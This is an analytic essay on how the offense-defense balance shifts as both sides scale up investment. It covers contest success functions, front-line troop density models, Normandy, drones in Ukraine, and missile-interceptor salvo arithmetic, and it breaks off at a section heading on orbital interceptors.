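# How the balance between attack and defense shifts as both sides invest more

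## What it means for the balance to change with scale

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of international security, describes how effective spending on attack is relative to spending on defense. Political scientists have used it since at least the 1970s to explain why war and arms races are more likely at some times than at others. Most of them treat the balance as a fixed property of an era and its weapons, which leaves out how it might change as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) took up that question in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* For example, if two neighboring countries each double their armies, does either become better able to invade the other? If spending on cyberattacks and spending on cybersecurity both double, do more attacks succeed, or fewer?

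Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that the balance between attack and defense can shift considerably even when both sides increase their investment by the same proportion. If only the ratio between their investments mattered, nothing would change. They argued that the direction of the shift depends on the kind of conflict and on how much the two sides were investing to begin with. The same question arises when budgets stay flat but a cheaper technology lets both sides do more, which is why it keeps coming up in discussions of AI.

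### From a fixed ratio to a function

Nearly all writers on the balance agree that it concerns the relative ease of attacking and defending. It is always specific to an aim, a form of conflict and a set of actors. A state might easily be able to black out a neighbor's power grid but have no hope of taking its capital, so it faces at least two balances with that neighbor at once.

Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article is the starting point for most of this literature, included two things in the balance between attack and defense: how much each side's investments achieve, and how much a side gains by moving first. Later writers, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, mostly treat the advantage of striking first as a separate subject. Jervis also gave the main reason the balance matters, which is that when attack is easy, each state has more to fear from its neighbors and more reason to strike first. Others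 dispute this inference. James Fearon suggested that easy conquest makes war more of a gamble, which may discourage cautious leaders from starting one. A shift toward attack therefore does not automatically make war more likely, and the two questions are best treated separately.

In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones gave a typical definition of the balance as the ratio of the attacker's investment to the defender's that the attacker needs to win. If a state has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. This definition is easy to use, but it makes the large assumption that the ratio is the same at every scale. If the balance is 3:1, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million, and $300 billion just enough to beat $100 billion.

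Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This ratio depends on the actual deployment, so it may change if the defender deploys twice as much. Although Glaser and Kaufmann did not draw attention to this, it makes the balance a function of what the defender spends rather than a constant. Treating the balance as a single number is still useful. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses an offense-defense balance parameter and traces how the equilibrium between states changes as that parameter moves. Such a model can show what follows from a shift in the balance, but a different kind is needed to show whether growing budgets would cause one.

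Battle records give the constant ratio little support, though they are a weak test. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles data on historical combat, sorted 30 engagements, mainly from the First World War, by the attacker's numerical advantage. Attackers won two of three cases at odds of about 2:1, two of three at odds between 2.5:1 and 2.8:1, and one of three at odds just above 3:1, where the other two were draws. With only three cases in each of these groups, the differences mean very little, but there is no sign of a threshold at 3:1. Sorting by ratio also hides any effect of scale, because a battle of ten thousand men against five thousand goes into the same group as one of a million against half a million.

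### Contest success functions and two measures

To bring scale back in, Garfinkel and Dafoe start from what economists call a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from what each side invests. Write A for the attacker's investment, D for the defender's and S for the attacker's success. Then

expected S = F(A, D).

Success can be a yes or no, in which case F is a probability, or a quantity, such as the area of land captured or the number of computer systems disrupted. This matters because many attacks, especially cyberattacks, succeed partly or by luck, while the older definitions treat victory as certain once the attacker reaches the required ratio.

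The function holds everything there is to know about how investments turn into outcomes, which is more than anyone can take in at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe draw two summary measures from it. The ratio for success fixes a level of success, T, and asks how cheaply the attacker can reach it:

ratio for success = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = T).

A higher value means an easier attack. If the attacker needs $3 million against $1 million, the value is one third, so this is the Lynn-Jones ratio turned upside down. The other measure, success at a fixed ratio, holds the proportion between the two investments constant and asks how well the attacker does. If the defender always invests q times as much as the attacker,

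success at a fixed ratio = F(D/q, D).

Both measures depend on D, and scaling is how they change as D grows. Scaling is offensive if the measures rise, meaning that growth in investment helps the attacker, and defensive if they fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling if the measures rise while investment is low and fall once it is high enough. They found this pattern in their models of both ground invasions and the search for software flaws.

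### A worked example

The best-known contest success function comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied how interest groups spend money to win favors from governments. In a version that allows the two sides to differ, the attacker's chance of success is

F(A, D) = A^r / (A^r + D^s),

where the exponents r and s set how strongly the result responds to extra spending by the attacker and by the defender.

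If r and s are equal, multiplying both budgets by ten multiplies every term by 10^r. This factor cancels, so the attacker's chances stay the same, whatever the ratio of the budgets and however large they are. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) point out in *Technologies of Conflict*, a survey of these functions, that this property is analytically convenient and that the convenience probably explains the formula's popularity. The standard tool of the economics of conflict therefore assumes that scale has no effect, for reasons that have little to do with evidence about conflict.

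Giving the defender a constant advantage does not make the balance depend on scale. Jia and Skaperdas describe a variant that multiplies each side's term by a constant. If both exponents are 1 and the constants are 3 for the defender and 1 for the attacker, an attacker who matches the defender's spending wins 25% of the time, whether each spends a thousand dollars or a billion. For even odds, the attacker must spend three times as much as the defender at any scale. Lynn-Jones's definition describes this situation, in which defense has an advantage that stays the same size.

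If the exponents differ, with r = 1 and s = 1.5, the defender's spending has the stronger effect as budgets grow. When both sides spend the same amount x, the formula then simplifies to 1 / (1 + √x).

| Each side spends | Attacker's chance if r = s | Attacker's chance if r = 1, s = 1.5 | Attacker's spending needed for a 50% chance (r = 1, s = 1.5) | Ratio for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
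| 4 | 50% | 33% | 8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 9% | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The last two columns show what the attacker would need for even odds against the defender's spending in the first column. When both sides spend equally, the attacker's chances fall from even to roughly one in eleven as spending rises. To keep the odds even, the attacker must match the defender's spending at the lowest level and spend ten times as much at the highest. If the exponents are swapped, the attacker's chances at equal spending rise instead, from 50% to 67% to 91%.

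The amount at which the sides start out even, here 1, depends on the choice of units. It could stand for a thousand dollars or a billion, and the exponents don't determine which. As the two budgets grow at a fixed ratio, this formula can shift the balance in only one direction, either toward the attacker or toward the defender. A function that first favors attack and then defense needs additional structure, such as a limit on the number of places where an attack can happen.

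Other formulas scale in other ways. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed one in which the gap between the two efforts counts, and their ratio does not:

F(A, D) = 1 / (1 + exp[k(D − A)]).

With k at 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses for illustration, an attacker who spends 20 against a defender's 10 succeeds about 60% of the time, and one who spends 200 against 100 succeeds 98% of the time. An attacker outspent two to one drops from about 40% to 2%, while equal opponents stay at 50%. In the difference form, growth helps whichever side already spends more, so whether scale favors attack depends on which side that is. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited clashes under near-ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield and full information. The difference form seemed to him a better fit where there are refuges to retreat to, information is poor and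 the winner gets tired.

It is not settled which form fits real wars better. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, built a formula that contains both forms as limiting cases and fitted it to battle data. According to Jia and Skaperdas, the ratio form did well on the European wars of the seventeenth century. This is weak evidence against the balance changing with scale, at least within single battles. It is much weaker evidence about a whole border or computer network, where the attacker chooses the place to fight. Better data would help. The largest collection covers battles from 1600 to 1989, but most are from the Second World War, and for those it records only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, which is not enough to tell whether size matters.

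All of these calculations take the two budgets as given. They don't determine how much each side would choose to spend, knowing that the other is choosing too.

### What counts as investment, and how technology changes it

So far "investment" has meant money, but Garfinkel and Dafoe also allow it to be measured as capability or utility. For an army, capability might mean headcount or "armored division equivalents", a unit that adjusts for the quality of a force. Utility means the value a side places on what it gives up to invest. Predicting behavior usually depends on utility, which is hard to measure. Money is easier to measure, but a dollar may buy very different things in two countries or two decades.

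The choice of unit affects how one describes new technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe see three main ways in which technology can move a balance.

Greater investment can create a new form of conflict with its own balance between attack and defense. For example, there was no cyber balance before there were computer networks to attack.

A new technology can change an existing form of conflict so that the same investments lead to a different result. Because of machine guns and barbed wire, an army attacking in 1914 would fare far worse than one attacking fifty years earlier, even if both sides' armies were the same size as before. Maschmeyer (2026) argues in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* that AI will probably strengthen cyber defense, because it is good at detection and struggles with deception. If he is right, the balance would shift toward the defender when both sides adopt AI, even if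 neither does any more work than before.

It can also leave the function alone and increase the amount that both sides put into it. Economic growth does this by making both sides richer, and cheaper tools do it by lowering the cost of each unit of capability. *Offense at Scale*, from the AI security company Irregular, argues that as models improve, an attacker's expected cost of a successful break-in drops and the number of attempts may rise considerably. Defenders then have more alerts to sort and more incidents to investigate. This argument rests on incentives rather than measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, and it does not require AI to be any better at attack than at defense.

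Whether a cheaper tool changes the function or the investment depends partly on how investment is measured. Suppose a new program halves the cost of finding a software flaw for everyone. If investment is measured in dollars, the function has changed, because a million dollars on each side now leads to a different outcome. If it is measured in flaws found, the function is the same and both sides have doubled their investment. Measuring investment by capability, such as flaws found, has a practical advantage because if the function stays the same, an analyst who knows its shape can work out what the next halving of costs will do.

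Garfinkel and Dafoe think scholars had an understandable reason to neglect how technology can shift the balance by increasing the numbers on each side. The literature developed around ground invasions and counted soldiers, whose numbers technology does not increase. But programs can be copied at almost no cost, and small drones may eventually be produced nearly as fast. There are also few clean historical examples, because weapons usually changed in kind while they were growing in number, and the two effects are hard to separate.

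Cheap AI can affect the balance through this third route. The simple version of the argument assumes that AI multiplies both sides' efforts by the same factor, but it may not. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), expects AI to help both attackers and defenders but warns that it may help attackers more. One reason it gives is that the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run. Where running them is expensive, the side with more money can buy more of the improvement, so the ratio changes with scale.

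### When growth helps the attacker first and the defender later

If a state builds a wall along only half of its border, the wall is close to useless, since an attacker can walk around the end of it. Extending the wall along the whole border doubles the cost but far more than doubles the protection.

Suppose the border is 100 miles long, each unit of the defender's money walls off one mile, and each unit of the attacker's money pays for one raiding party. No party can cross the wall, but any party that reaches an open mile gets through. If both sides spend the same amount and the attacker can see where the gaps are, 25 parties get through when each side spends 25, 50 when each spends 50, and 99 when each spends 99. When each spends 100, the wall is complete and no parties get through. The ratio for success, which is the defender's budget divided by the budget the attacker needs to succeed,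 follows the same pattern. To get ten parties across, the attacker needs a budget of ten as long as a gap remains, so the ratio rises from 2.5 to 5 to 9.9. It drops to zero when the wall is complete because no attacking budget is large enough.

The sudden drop at the end results from assuming that the attacker can see everything. An attacker who picks crossing points blindly gets about 19 parties through at a spending level of 25, 25 at 50, about 19 at 75, and none at 100. Growth still helps the attacker first and the defender later, but the shift comes at half coverage rather than when the defender covers the last mile.

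In the 1930s, France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but did not extend the line along the Belgian frontier, in significant part because of the cost. Germany's 1940 plan relied critically on this gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the defense would plausibly have done better in a war where both countries had twice the resources. This is reasonable, but it assumes that France would have spent its extra money on closing the gap, and that Germany would have bought more of the same army rather than a new way over or around the fortifications.

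Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize from such cases by treating any target as an attack surface, the set of all points at which an attack could succeed. Each side's investment buys coverage of those points, up to some useful maximum. What happens at each point depends on the two sides' coverage there, and the results at all the points add up to the result of the whole attack. They then state four conditions which, if all of them hold, guarantee offensive-then-defensive scaling at a fixed ratio:

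- Local defense superiority: at a point that the defender has covered as fully as is useful, the attacker achieves roughly nothing.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender covers every point that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker's coverage of at least one point is likely to exceed the defender's by enough to produce a real success there.
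- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves roughly nothing if it fails at every point, and something substantial if it succeeds at even one.

The border wall meets all four conditions. No party can cross a finished section, 100 units of money are enough to finish every section, any smaller sum leaves a gap, and getting even one party into the country counts as some success. With no investment there is no attack, so the attacker's success starts at zero. It can rise while the wall has gaps, but once the defender has invested enough to close them all, it must fall back to about zero.

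Small changes to the wall example show what each condition contributes. If one party in twenty can climb over the wall, local defense superiority fails. The number of intruders still drops sharply when the wall closes, to five out of 100, but it then grows with the size of the attack, to ten out of 200 and fifty out of 1,000. If the border lengthens as fast as the defender can build, the defender never reaches saturation, and the attacker may go on gaining indefinitely. If a raid needs twenty parties inside the country at once to accomplish anything, aggregative success fails, and a single gap in the wall may be harmless.

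The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a conflict that fails one of them might still show the same pattern for some other reason. Missiles, software, networks and pathogens differ in which of the conditions they meet, so each has to be checked separately.

Even where all four conditions hold, they don't determine how much investment it takes to reach the turn. In the wall example, it came at 50 or at 99 depending only on what the attacker could see. For a real target, the turn might lie far beyond what the defender could ever afford, in which case growth favors the attacker in practice. The general model also treats a conflict as a single round, without reinforcements or a second wave. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that further rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they had not explored the question in depth.

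## Armies holding and breaking a front line

In a 1960 article on the ratio of troops to space, the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart compared battles of the two world wars and concluded that the attacker's numerical advantage was a poor guide to the result. On the Western Front in 1915, German troops held their line against local odds of about five to one. Late in the Second World War they held out for significant periods against five or even seven to one. Yet in May 1940 the Allies in France lost quickly to a weaker attacker.

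Liddell Hart argued that a defender needs enough troops to cover the whole front with interlocking fire. If the defender has that many, even an attacker with far superior numbers can advance only slowly and with heavy losses, but if it has fewer, an attacker with little or no advantage may break through and win quickly. Because this minimum depends on the length of the front and not on the size of the attacking army, two countries that both halve their forces could make invasion easier.

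The historical evidence for this argument is weaker than it looks. *Defense at Low Force Levels* (Biddle, Gray and colleagues, 1991) points out that Liddell Hart counted troops inconsistently, including reserves in some cases but not others. He also treated a defense as successful if it held for a long time against superior numbers, even if it eventually lost, so the German defense of Normandy in 1944 counts as a success. The minimum number of troops he thought necessary to hold a line also fell over time. By his figures, armies held their lines with 20,000 men per mile in the Napoleonic Wars, 5,000 late in the American Civil War and 600 to 800 in the Boer War. He attributed this decline to better weapons, transport and communications, which means that any minimum applies only to the technology of its time.

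Fronts with the same average density can also differ in whether they have gaps. Jean Colin, a French officer writing in 1912, compared two battles of the Russo-Japanese War in which the Russians had about four men per meter of front. At Sha-ho they held separate strongpoints, which the Japanese defeated one at a time. At Mukden they spread their troops evenly along an unbroken trench, and the front held until the battle was decided on the flanks. Colin attributed the different results to the continuous line, though he also credited the Japanese at Sha-ho with better morale and small-unit training.

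In the 1980s the political scientist John Mearsheimer applied Liddell Hart's idea to a possible Soviet invasion of West Germany. He argued that roads and terrain would limit the attacker to about one brigade for every 7 kilometers of front, and any others would have to wait behind. If NATO kept one brigade for every 15 kilometers, the attacker would outnumber it by only about two to one in the first assault. Mearsheimer thought an attacker needed three to one, so he considered a quick breakthrough unlikely. In *Mearsheimer's Folly*, White (2017) argues that Mearsheimer was clearly wrong about what NATO's forces could do, which is a separate question from whether density works as he described.

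### A race between attacker and reserves

Biddle and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the US government, studied how far NATO could cut its forces after the Cold War. They modeled an invasion as a race between attacker and defender. The attacker masses troops at one point on the border. The defender does not know where, so it spreads some troops along the whole border and keeps the rest as a mobile reserve, which moves to the point of attack once the defender finds it.

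Halving both armies gives the attacker a head start in this race. The defender has half as many troops at the point of attack, but the first assault wave stays the same size, because terrain limits its size and the attacker still has enough troops to fill the space. At very low force levels, however, the attacker has too few troops to protect captured ground from counterattack. Clausewitz similarly observed after the Napoleonic Wars that an army of 500,000 might be able to march to Moscow, but one of 50,000 never could, even with a more favorable ratio of attackers to defenders.

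Biddle and colleagues used a model to calculate how much territory an attacker would gain on an 850-kilometer front, counting a tank, or an armored carrier with its infantry, as one vehicle. As both armies grow in the same proportion, the attacker's gains rise until the defender has about 10,000 to 15,000 vehicles, then gradually fall, which is offensive-then-defensive scaling. NATO was expected to keep about 37,000 vehicles after the cuts then under negotiation, well above that range, so cutting both armies further in the same proportion would have helped the attacker.

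But Biddle and colleagues found that the defense suddenly fails below some minimum density only if the defender doesn't adapt. When the defender kept to the shallow deployment that suits a large army, the defense collapsed below about 40,000 vehicles. When the defender could deploy in greater depth, hold back more reserves and counterattack more, the attacker's gains grew only modestly as forces shrank. The ratio between the armies could easily matter more than their size. A defender with 50,000 vehicles facing twice as many lost about 100 kilometers, while one with 25,000 facing an equal force lost less than 50. These results come from a model that its makers tested against a more detailed combat simulation, so they show what follows from plausible assumptions and are weaker evidence about real campaigns.

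### A simple model of the front

Garfinkel and Dafoe built a much simpler model to isolate the mechanism. The front has N points where the attacker might strike. Neither side can usefully put more than M units of force at one point, because crowded troops endanger one another, get in each other's way and are easy targets for artillery. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than B times as many troops there as the defender. They measure the attacker's success by the size of the force that gets through.

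The defender, who cannot tell where the attack will come, spreads his total force D evenly, so each point has D/N. The attacker fills one point up to the maximum M, then a second, and so on until his total force A runs out. Each defender at an attacked point costs the attacker B units. If a is the attacking force at a point and d the defending force, then

force that breaks through = the sum, over all N points, of max(0, a − B × d).

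Suppose a front line has 10 points, the attacker must outnumber the defenders at a point by more than 2 to 1 to break through, and at most 1 unit fits at a point. If each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 units at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 units (twice the number of defenders there), and gets 0.8 through. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 at every point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points and loses 0.4 at each, so 1.2 get through.

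| Each side's force | Defenders at each point | Share of attackers who get through | Force that breaks through | Attackers needed to get 1 unit through | Ratio for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 80% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 40% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0 | no number is enough | 0 |

For the last two columns, the attacker's aim is to get one unit past the defenders in that row.

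As the armies grow, the attacker can strike at more points but loses more at each of them. The extra points matter more at first, but the losses eventually outweigh them. With five units on each side, the defenders are dense enough to destroy everything the attacker can fit at a point.

The defender can hold the whole front once its density reaches M/B, which here takes 10 × 1/2 = 5 units. This threshold does not depend on the attacker's total force, so the formula reproduces Liddell Hart's minimum. Mearsheimer's figures also fit the formula. If attackers can mass one brigade per 7 kilometers and need three-to-one odds, one defending brigade per 21 kilometers is just enough, so his rule of one per 15 kilometers leaves a margin.

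This result depends on the limit on crowding. Without it, the attacker would send everything to a single point and always get 80% of his force through. With five units, he would get four across the line instead of none, and growth would help him at every scale.

### Normandy

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944. The Allies needed far more troops than the Germans where they came ashore. They ran a long disinformation campaign to keep the Germans uncertain about the location, and the German army had to divide its forces among many plausible sites. Although the Allies heavily outnumbered the defenders where they landed, they suffered several times as many casualties because landing from the sea is so difficult. They were also close to the limit on how many troops they could crowd into the landing area. Even with the troops spread over five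 beaches and arriving in waves, there was congestion, especially on Sword Beach.

In the model, deception increases the number of points the defender has to cover. If each side has three units and the German defenders must guard 20 points instead of 10, 2.1 attacking units get through instead of 1.2, and the force needed to close the front doubles from 5 to 10.

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have held every plausible site more comfortably, and that with much smaller forces, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything inland. Both claims are plausible, but nobody can check them. The model also fits the landings badly in one respect, because its formula covers only one round of battle, while troops who could not fit on the beaches in the first wave came ashore later.

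### How much depends on the assumptions

Biddle and colleagues reject any minimum number of defenders that ignores the attacker's size. In their model, a larger attacking army can keep going for longer, because troops from the rear replace losses and guard the flanks of the advance. In the formula, by contrast, five units of defenders can stop any number of attackers.

What an attacker gains from a breakthrough also depends on the defender's reserves. In the spring of 1918 German attacks broke through the Allied line, but Allied reserves arrived in time to contain them. In May 1940 the Allies had left the Ardennes thinly defended and had only a small, slow central reserve, so a breakthrough there led to the fall of France. The number of troops who get through the line is therefore only a rough guide to how much an invasion achieves. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that adding reinforcements to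 their model in reasonable ways did not change its basic mechanism. The model by Biddle and colleagues, which includes reserves on both sides, supports the direction of the effect, but it suggests that the attacker's gains decline gradually, whereas in the simple formula they fall to zero.

Real fronts are also uneven. Mountains and rivers can shorten the line a defender has to hold, which raises his density without extra troops. Relying on terrain is risky. The French in 1940 and the Americans in 1944 both underestimated how suitable the Ardennes forest was for an attack. Obstacles that the defender builds help less than one might expect. Biddle and colleagues tested a package of barriers that almost tripled the attacker's relative losses at a given speed. At low densities, the attacker's gains fell by much less than a factor of three because he slowed down to clear the obstacles. With 20,000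 defending vehicles, the attacker's best speed dropped from 1.6 to 0.9 kilometers per hour.

Another assumption is that the attacker's losses at a point are proportional to the number of defenders there. This resembles the linear law of Frederick Lanchester, an engineer who described combat mathematically during the First World War. His linear law says that a side's strength is its number of fighters multiplied by the quality of each, and it suits hand-to-hand fighting or unaimed fire. His square law suits aimed fire, where strength depends on the square of the number because a larger side both shoots more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Under both laws, increasing both armies by the same factor doesn't change which side wins or what fraction of its troops survive. For example, under the square law, an army that outnumbers an equally good enemy two to one destroys it and keeps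 87% of its own troops, whether it began with a hundred or a million.

If the square law applies at each point of the front, with break-even odds still two-to-one and the defender still evenly spread, the force that breaks through becomes about 1.0, 1.8, 2.4, 2.4 and 0 at one to five units. The attacker does better, and his breakthrough force starts to shrink later, but nothing gets through at five units, as before. If the defender can hide where his forces are, he can do better by holding some points at full strength and leaving the others empty. The attacker then strikes without knowing which points are empty, and the average force that gets through returns to the original 0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.

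Dominic Johnson and Niall MacKay used Lanchester's laws to study conflict in human evolution. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, Johnson and MacKay suggested that defense may be harder in fights between small societies, such as groups of hunter-gatherers, than in wars between countries. This would make sense if small groups have too few fighters to cover their territory, but small societies also differ from countries in many other ways.

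Analysts also dispute the odds an attacker needs. Mearsheimer and the military analyst Joshua Epstein argued at length over Mearsheimer's use of the three-to-one rule, mostly in the journal *International Security*. According to The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), Epstein cited battle data collected by the historian Trevor Dupuy, Mearsheimer challenged the data, and the editors ended the exchange after Dupuy published a reply in 1989. The Dupuy Institute has since found a very clear relationship between force ratios and outcomes in 672 division-level engagements fought between 1904 and 1991. This finding shows that odds matter, but it doesn't establish the three-to-one rule as a law. US Army planners use a table of historical ratios only as a starting point, and their instructions describe the resulting estimate as "largely subjective".

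The model requires local defense superiority, as with the border wall, but the ratio does not have to be three to one. The front in the example closes at 3.3 units if the attacker needs three to one, and at 6.7 units if he needs only 1.5 to one.

### Ukraine

The first two years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine broadly fit the older theory. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through a thinly held part of the Russian line in the Kharkiv region and advanced tens of kilometers within days. In the summer of 2023 they made little progress in the south against a line with more troops, deep minefields and prepared fortifications. The two cases also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show how much troop density contributed.

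Since then, the line has thinned but is still hard to break. Trench Art's *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones* describes a profound shortage of Ukrainian infantry and nearly deserted positions. Russia narrowed the gap in drone capability in 2025 but did not achieve a decisive breakthrough, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026). From Liddell Hart's historical figures, one would have expected an attacker to break through so thin a line and fight a war of movement behind it. Russia's advances at Pokrovsk followed months of air attacks on Ukrainian supply lines, as the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025) explains, and did not come from a sudden breakthrough.

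The most likely explanation is that drones changed the function itself. A Ukrainian corps commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* said that neither side could move freely within 20 to 25 kilometers of the line, and expected this to grow to 30 by the end of 2026. Drones find and strike large groups before they reach the front, so an attacker has a harder time achieving surprise and can usefully mass far fewer troops. Armies have been spreading out since the Napoleonic Wars as weapons became deadlier, but drones have taken this much further. In the worked example, if the largest force that can usefully gather at one point falls from 1 unit to 0.2, the defender can close the front with one unit instead of five, so a thin line that would once have broken may now hold.

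Russian tactics have changed to match. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* describes infiltration as the main form of Russian attack since 2025. Groups of one to three soldiers slip past Ukrainian positions, gather behind them, and then help a larger group attack a strongpoint. The front-line model assumes that attackers must destroy all the defenders at a point before they can pass it, but infiltrators don't have to. They also have many more places to get through, because a gap too small for a company may be wide enough for two men. This makes the front hard to locate. Maurin (2026), in *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine*, recalls being sent to occupy a tree line near Pokrovsk whose status on a public map of the war had been shifting for days.

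Some evidence suggests that Ukraine has not yet saturated its front with troops, so adding more would still help. According to an analysis quoted in RUSI's *The 745 miles at the heart of the war with Russia* (2026), Ukraine needs stronger front-line units to stop infiltration. The think tank CEPA reports that Ukrainian forces lack the troops to clear and hold ground after drone strikes, and that bad weather limits what drones can do. Drones are thus an imperfect substitute for infantry. But this evidence is about Ukraine alone adding troops, and doesn't show what would happen if Russia added them in the same proportion, which the scaling models address.

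The war is therefore poor evidence for or against a turn from offensive to defensive scaling. Covering a front with fire still helps explain why thin lines hold, but the number of soldiers per kilometer no longer measures that coverage. Testing the models properly would require knowing how the attacker's maximum useful concentration and the odds needed to break through changed as drones spread, then comparing sectors where both armies were large with sectors where both were small. The current pattern may not last. The Institute for the Study of War sees new mechanized attacks and Ukraine's intermediate-range strikes as the start of another phase of the war.

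## Missiles and drones against a defended target

Once a defender has enough troops to cover a front line without gaps, further growth on both sides favors him. A defender against missiles may never reach a similar point, because as long as interceptors sometimes miss, a larger salvo lands more missiles on the target even if the defense grows in proportion. This can hold however much the two sides spend.

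Garfinkel and Dafoe show this with a model from *Combat Modeling*, a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. An attacker fires A missiles at a ship and the defender fires D interceptors, with an equal number going after each missile. An interceptor has a probability P of hitting its own missile and no chance of hitting any other. A missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship with probability Q. The average number of hits is then

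E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

The exponent D/A is the number of interceptors per missile. A missile survives only if all of its interceptors miss, which has probability (1 − P)^(D/A). If both sides grow at a fixed ratio, this probability stays the same, so the number of hits rises in proportion to the size of the salvo.

Suppose an interceptor works 80% of the time, every surviving missile hits, and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. The chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. On average, a salvo of 10 missiles scores 0.4 hits, a salvo of 100 scores 4, and a salvo of 1,000 scores 40. The chance that nothing gets through drops from 66% to 2% and then to practically zero.

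The defense stops 96% of the missiles in all three cases, so how much the growth matters depends on the target. One hit may cripple a warship, and one nuclear warhead can destroy a city, so the number of hits matters most for those targets. An attacker who is wearing down a country's power stations may care more about how many missiles each hit takes, which stays at 25 whatever the size of the salvo.

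### How many more interceptors it takes

The defender can also hold the number of hits down by growing faster than the attacker, and the formula shows how much faster.

| Missiles in the salvo | Average hits with two interceptors per missile | Interceptors per missile that keep the average at 0.4 or less | Total interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 5 | 5,000 |
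| 10,000 | 400 | 7 | 70,000 |

As a salvo grows, the number of interceptors needed per missile rises in uneven steps because interceptors come in whole numbers. On average, a salvo ten times as large requires about 1.4 more interceptors per missile, so the ratio the defender needs grows only with the logarithm of the salvo's size. The same is true in some models of layered computer networks.

The ratio of interceptors to missiles at which an attacker can expect one hit rises just as slowly. The attacker needs about a dozen missiles against 20 interceptors and about 500 against 2,000, so the ratio goes from 1.7 to about 4. By both measures, growth on both sides favors the attacker, but a defender who is much richer, or whose interceptors are much cheaper than the missiles, could keep up for a long time.

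This optimistic conclusion depends on interceptors failing independently. If 1% of the missiles carry a decoy or jammer that defeats every interceptor, then 10 out of 1,000 missiles get through no matter how many interceptors the defender fires. A radar failure could be worse because it may affect every shot at once.

The formula also assumes that the defender fires everything in one round. A defender with time to see which interceptors missed can fire 1,000 at 1,000 missiles and then 200 more at the survivors. Forty missiles still hit the target, but the defender uses 1,200 interceptors instead of 2,000. The number of hits still grows with the size of the salvo.

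Another common model, the salvo equations of the naval tactician Wayne Hughes, gives a different answer. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis 2025) uses these equations, among other tools, to explain the effect of cheap drones. In them, a defense destroys incoming missiles up to a certain capacity, and the rest get through. If 100 missiles meet a capacity of 80, 20 get through, and if both numbers are ten times as large, 200 do. But if the capacity is 120 for every 100 missiles, none get through at either scale. Growth at a fixed ratio therefore helps only an attacker who could already overload the defense. In the salvo formula of Washburn and Kress, such growth steadily helps the attacker at any ratio, because some missiles always get past the interceptors.

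### Why the defender may never fill the sky

The formula would stop applying if the defender could launch so many interceptors that every path to the ship ran into one. At that point, called saturation, no missiles would hit the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defenses can reach saturation, even with an essentially unlimited supply of interceptors. Interceptors in a crowded sky get in each other's way and may destroy one another, and a single ship can carry and launch only a limited number.

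The limit on how many interceptors a ship can launch can matter well before the sky is crowded. Suppose a ship carries 96 interceptors that each work 80% of the time. If 48 missiles attack, it can fire two interceptors at each, and about two missiles get through. Against 96 missiles, it has one interceptor for each, and about 19 get through. Against 200 missiles, 104 face no interceptor, and about 123 get through in total. Beyond 96 missiles, each one added to the salvo increases the number that get through by one.

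The defender's problem is worse when it has many places to defend. If an attacker can send 100 missiles at any one of ten cities, and an interceptor can protect only the city where it is based, the defender needs 400 interceptors at each city, or 4,000 in total, to keep the average number of hits at 0.4. The attacker has the same advantage as an army that can choose where to attack along a long front. Interceptors with a longer range reduce the problem because several cities can share them, but they usually cost more.

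Analysts often summarize the balance with a cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender must spend to stop one more missile or drone, divided by what that weapon costs the attacker. For example, the US Navy's SM-3 Block IIA interceptor costs nearly $30 million. Firing two of them at a missile that costs $5 million gives a ratio of about 12 to 1.

Intercepting an attack can still be worthwhile when the defense costs more than the attack. For example, it makes sense to spend $60 million to save a $2 billion warship. The cost ratio matters more in a long war or an arms race, where the side that spends more on each exchange is likely to run out first.

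### Interceptors in orbit

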